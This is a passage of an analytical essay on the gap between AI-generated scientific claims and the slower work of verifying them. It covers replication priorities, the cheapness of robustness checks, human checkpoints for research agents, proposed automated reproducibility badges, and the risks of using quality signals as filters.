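Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a similar imbalance, arguing that AI agents have made hypotheses plentiful and easy to produce, while testing them remains slow outside mathematics and computer science. For example, Gary Peltz of Stanford chose two existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, and the company's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's did. That success made more testing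 necessary, because a drug that works on cells may still fail in patients.

Google DeepMind has an interest in this account. It makes Co-Scientist, is investing in automated laboratories, and recommends that governments pay for more facilities to test what agents propose. It also funds independent scientists to test hypotheses generated with Co-Scientist, so in those cases it pays the people who check its product. But regardless of the company's interest, the arithmetic of the hundred-day study shows that discovery can't speed up much while verification stays slow. Cornelio and colleagues, most of whom work at IBM or Samsung, reach the same conclusion.

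More laboratories would help, but so would agents that are better at judging which of their own ideas are weak, because laboratories would then have fewer to test. Google DeepMind's researchers want models to express more realistic confidence, but say nobody has yet solved this for open-ended scientific reasoning.

According to Google DeepMind, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has put $100 million towards a national network of automated laboratories. This could pay for a lot of replication. If automation cut the experiment in the hundred-day study from 60 days to 30, the laboratory could run it twice and still finish in 62 days. But robots can't make cells grow faster, and they suit only some fields. They can also repeat a mistake, as a second run at the A-Lab would have done.

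### Will the gap grow 30,000-fold?

Mo bases the estimate of how fast the verification gap will grow on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that agents can complete half the time. If this length doubles every seven months, it will double about eight times in five years, growing roughly 250-fold (2⁸). If it doubles every four months, it will double fifteen times, growing roughly 30,000-fold (2¹⁵).

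This leaves out AI checkers such as Claude Code. If agents speed up checking as much as they speed up production, the ratio between the two doesn't change.

Output also grows more slowly than the agents' abilities. In the hundred-day study, a twentyfold improvement in analysis produces only 1.6 times as many studies. Measured growth in papers is far slower than Mo's extrapolation. The five leading AI conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, or a little more than threefold growth every five years. Output can jump much faster where no experiment is necessary, as when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in one day, but this doesn't justify applying the same growth rate to all of science.

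Proportional growth in the gap between claims produced and claims checked is also a misleading measure, because it depends on the gap's initial size. If a field produces 100 claims a month and checks 90, the gap is 10. If production doubles while checking stays the same, the gap grows elevenfold, to 110. If the field had checked only 10 claims a month, the gap would have grown from 90 to 190, about twofold, even though far less of the work was checked. The share of claims checked is easier to interpret.

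### From 50 robustness checks to 7,000

When analysis takes little work, robustness checks can also become less informative. Economists usually report several with a result. These have been convincing partly because each one took work, which limited how many a researcher could try before picking the favourable ones.

Nic Fishman, a statistician at Harvard, and Gabriel Sekeres, an economist at Cornell, modelled what happens when that work becomes cheap. In their model, a researcher runs analyses one at a time, each at a cost, decides when to stop, and shows the journal only the favourable results. The journal can't see the rest. As dyb explains, Fishman and Sekeres used the comparison of 14 minutes with 40 hours to estimate that an analysis now costs 1/172 as much as before. They estimated the model's other values from 103 economics papers. A journal that used to ask for 50 favourable checks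 would now need 6,994 to keep false findings at 5% of those it accepts.

Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, explains the mechanism with a simpler model. Suppose a journal asks for five favourable checks. As in the earlier example, one hypothesis in ten is true, a true one passes each check 80% of the time, and a false one passes 5% of the time. His formula then gives these results:

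| Analyses the researcher tried | Chance that a false hypothesis gets five favourable checks | Chance that a hypothesis with five favourable checks is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 56% | 16% |
| 200 | 97% | 10% |

The journal sees the same five checks in each case. After 200 attempts, those checks leave the probability at about 10%, where it was before anyone ran an analysis. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) derives the same limit for a researcher who can keep trying analyses indefinitely and doesn't publish negative results.

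According to dyb, Fishman and Sekeres use the figure of 7,000 checks to show that counting checks no longer makes sense. They don't want journals to demand that many, which would take an editor 117 hours per paper at one minute each. Stricter significance thresholds don't solve the problem either, because researchers can search longer to meet them. Fishman and Sekeres propose that researchers commit in advance to a machine-readable list of all the reasonable analyses. A second agent would review the list, and a program would then run everything on it.

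Sekeres shows that an editor could also pick checks from such a list at random. In the example, one favourable check chosen this way raises the probability that the hypothesis is true from 10% to 64%, and two raise it to 97%, no matter how many analyses the researcher has tried.

These percentages are too optimistic for real data because the simple model assumes that analyses of the same data err independently. The larger model allows for some dependence between analyses but counts very strong results as true, even though a flaw in the data can also produce them. The figure of 7,000 is also based on a single timing comparison and on papers from one field.

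Another weakness is that the researcher can choose the hypothesis after looking at the data. An agent could test a thousand hypotheses privately, pick the most successful one and only then write the list. Sekeres says his model doesn't cover this. Shin (2026) demonstrates a partial remedy in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*. He had agents search for better ways to combine economic forecasts, logged the search, and tested the results on data held back until the search was over. The log shows how many methods the agents tried. The held-back data help separate real improvements from lucky ones but, like any ordinary holdout set, work only once.

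### Where to spend limited checking

A field that can't repeat every experiment has to choose which ones to repeat. Suppose laboratories like the one in the example produce 100 findings, 36 of them false. Ten, as likely to be false as the rest, each become the basis for eight later studies, and nobody uses the other 90. Without any repeats, later researchers lose about 1,790 days.

| Policy | Days spent on repeats | Later days saved | Net result |
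|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat all 100 | 6,000 | 1,700 | 4,300 lost |
| Repeat ten at random | 600 | 170 | 430 lost |
| Repeat the ten that others will use | 600 | 1,700 | 1,100 gained |

The best policy is to replicate a finding just before others start to rely on it. Nobody has to predict which findings will become important, because the first proposal to build on a result can trigger the replication. A funder could pay for it once and share the outcome, so eight teams don't each repeat the same experiment. In an automated system, the rule has to be part of the software, since an agent might otherwise start dozens of follow-up studies within a day.

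Random samples save little time in this example, but they show how often a laboratory's or an agent's results are wrong, including results that nobody thought important enough to check. They also give authors a reason to be careful with every paper, if the authors know that any of them could be selected. A field could therefore spend most of its budget on findings that others are about to use and keep a small part for a random sample.

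Some findings deserve replication even if no researcher builds on them. A school might change its timetable because of the survey of pupils, and a doctor might change a treatment because of a single trial. Mo's tiers therefore reserve full human review for high-stakes claims and leave routine checks to software.

Mo also suggests checkpoints that make an agent wait for a person when it moves to a new stage of the research, uses a set amount of computing, produces unusual output or reports low confidence. The low-confidence trigger is the least reliable, because an agent that is confidently wrong will carry on. The delay depends on how quickly people respond. If the agent in the hundred-day study stops three times and waits a day each time, the study takes 65 days instead of 62, a small increase. The same stops would lengthen a purely computational study from two days to five.

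Mo would relax supervision for agents that have proved reliable in a particular field. This would save reviewers' time, but she points out that a provider can change a model without telling its users. A good record should therefore count only for the model version that produced it.

### Proposals for public funding

Brodeur and Barbarioli want the US government to fund automatic checks of computational papers at publication. When an author submits a paper, one agent would extract its results and a second would run the code to see whether it produces them. A third would look for coding errors and irregular data, and a fourth would try reasonable robustness checks. Each part of the analysis would get a green, amber or red badge, which readers would also see if the journal published the paper.

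The pilot would cost $10 million over three years, including $1 million in computing credits, and cover 15,000 papers. That comes to about $670 per paper. Most of the money would go to developing the system, so later papers should cost less. Brodeur and Barbarioli expect publishers and universities to take over the costs afterwards.

The proposed system would cost little compared with the estimated $28 billion misspent on irreproducible preclinical research. But that research includes experiments on cells and animals, and rerunning code can't show whether those would work again. The system could prevent only the part of the loss that comes from faulty computation.

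The budget may also underestimate the human work. If the system wrongly gave a red badge to 2% of the papers, someone would have to hear appeals from 300 teams of authors. The proposal relies on volunteer graduate students for quality control. Data & Society's *Response to the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP) Request for Information* (2025) asks federal agencies to fund shared collections of reference outputs and agreed limits on how far an AI system's results may vary. These could reduce false alarms by helping a checker tell an ordinary difference between two runs from a real discrepancy.

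The Aspen Institute's *Building the Future of Science* (2026) takes a broader approach, with recommendations on research infrastructure, data governance and the trustworthiness of science. Its editors treat these as closely connected, which makes sense for budgets because a university that uses all its computing resources to produce results has none left to check them. The recommendations come from discussions in the summer of 2026. Reviewers who hadn't taken part then judged whether each proposal was realistic and gave responsibility to the right people. In all, 47 people from seven countries contributed. This process is a good way to find out what institutions would accept, but finding out how many errors a measure catches for its cost requires trials.

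### When a check becomes a target

Brodeur and Barbarioli want federal agencies to start requiring the badges for grants in the third year. Researchers would then have a strong reason to work towards a green badge, whether or not this made their findings more reliable.

Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, objects to using replicability, robustness or preregistration to decide which research deserves attention. She distinguishes this epistemic filtering, which ranks or rejects papers by supposed signs of quality, from integrity filtering, which checks whether a paper is what it claims to be. She accepts integrity filtering, such as testing whether the code produces the reported numbers or whether the cited papers exist.

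She argues that these are weak signs of truth. A real effect can fail to replicate because the study is too small, and a false one can replicate every time if each study repeats the same faulty measurement. The share of favourable results in a multiverse analysis is also a weak sign, because it depends on which analyses someone chose to include. A rule that rewards preregistration could also discourage exploratory work, in which researchers don't yet know what to test.

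Hullman illustrates this with a model based on 100 psychology replications. With no other information about a study, the chance that its effect has the right direction is 78%. Learning whether the result was significant, or whether it replicated, doesn't help a reviewer who flags an effect only if its direction is probably wrong. It does help in judging whether the study could measure its effect precisely enough, which only 21% of studies could. So the value of a replication depends on the decision it informs. But her example treats flagging a correct effect and missing a wrong one as equally bad. A doctor who wants to be 95% sure that a drug helps rather than harms can't act on 78%, and a successful replication might change that decision.

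She also expects researchers to neglect whatever the filter doesn't measure, such as better theories. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models how this neglect could become permanent. In the model, authors choose between exploratory research and work designed for acceptance, and reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick judgment by superficial signs.

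A made-up example shows how quick reviewing can change authors' incentives. Suppose acceptance is worth 100 points to an author, and the effort subtracts 30 points for exploratory work and 10 for work designed for acceptance. Careful reviewers accept 60% of exploratory papers and 30% of papers designed for acceptance, while quick reviewers accept 30% and 50%. Exploratory work then gives authors a higher expected score as long as fewer than 20% of reviews are quick. If AI reduces the effort for work designed for acceptance from 10 points to 2, that threshold falls to 4%.

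More such papers also give reviewers more work, and so more reason to judge quickly. Once both habits are common, neither side gains by changing alone. Liu and colleagues find that audits and rewards for careful reviewers can reverse the process, and that temporary support can be enough if it changes enough people's habits. They don't claim to know how close any real conference is to this point. They cite an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers with fabricated results, so the superficial signs are evidently easy to fake.

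Two other models describe how AI tools weaken selection by making papers easier to write or fix. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) considers an editor who gives more ambitious papers closer scrutiny. This scrutiny separates strong researchers from weak ones only while ambitious papers are hard to produce, so the separation disappears when drafting becomes easier. In *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026), a journal screens papers with an AI tool that authors can also use. If the faults it flags are easy to fix, every paper passes, and passing no longer distinguishes good papers from bad ones.

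Fixing real errors often makes a paper better, though that model assumes it doesn't. An author who uses the tool to find and correct a mistake in the units has improved the paper, even if the tool can no longer rank it above others. By contrast, an author can raise a robustness score by leaving awkward analyses off the list, without improving the paper.

The best reply to Hullman's objection is therefore to use replication and robustness checks to find errors, not to rank papers. She similarly considers multiverse analysis most defensible as a tool for criticism. In Gao and Xiao's assessment, for example, Paper J's score of 47% would have put it near the top of a ranking, but a closer look showed that the effect appeared before its supposed cause. Authors can answer a specific finding like this, and readers can judge the answer.

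Reviewers with little time tend to trust the flags a system shows them, so leaving the final decision to people doesn't remove the danger. Some decisions also require a threshold. A regulator, for example, has to approve a drug or refuse it. For such cases, Hullman asks the developers of AI review tools to state what each signal measures, which decision it should inform, when it can mislead and how authors are likely to adapt to it. The Replication Engine could avoid much of the problem by giving editors and authors a list of discrepancies instead of a coloured badge.
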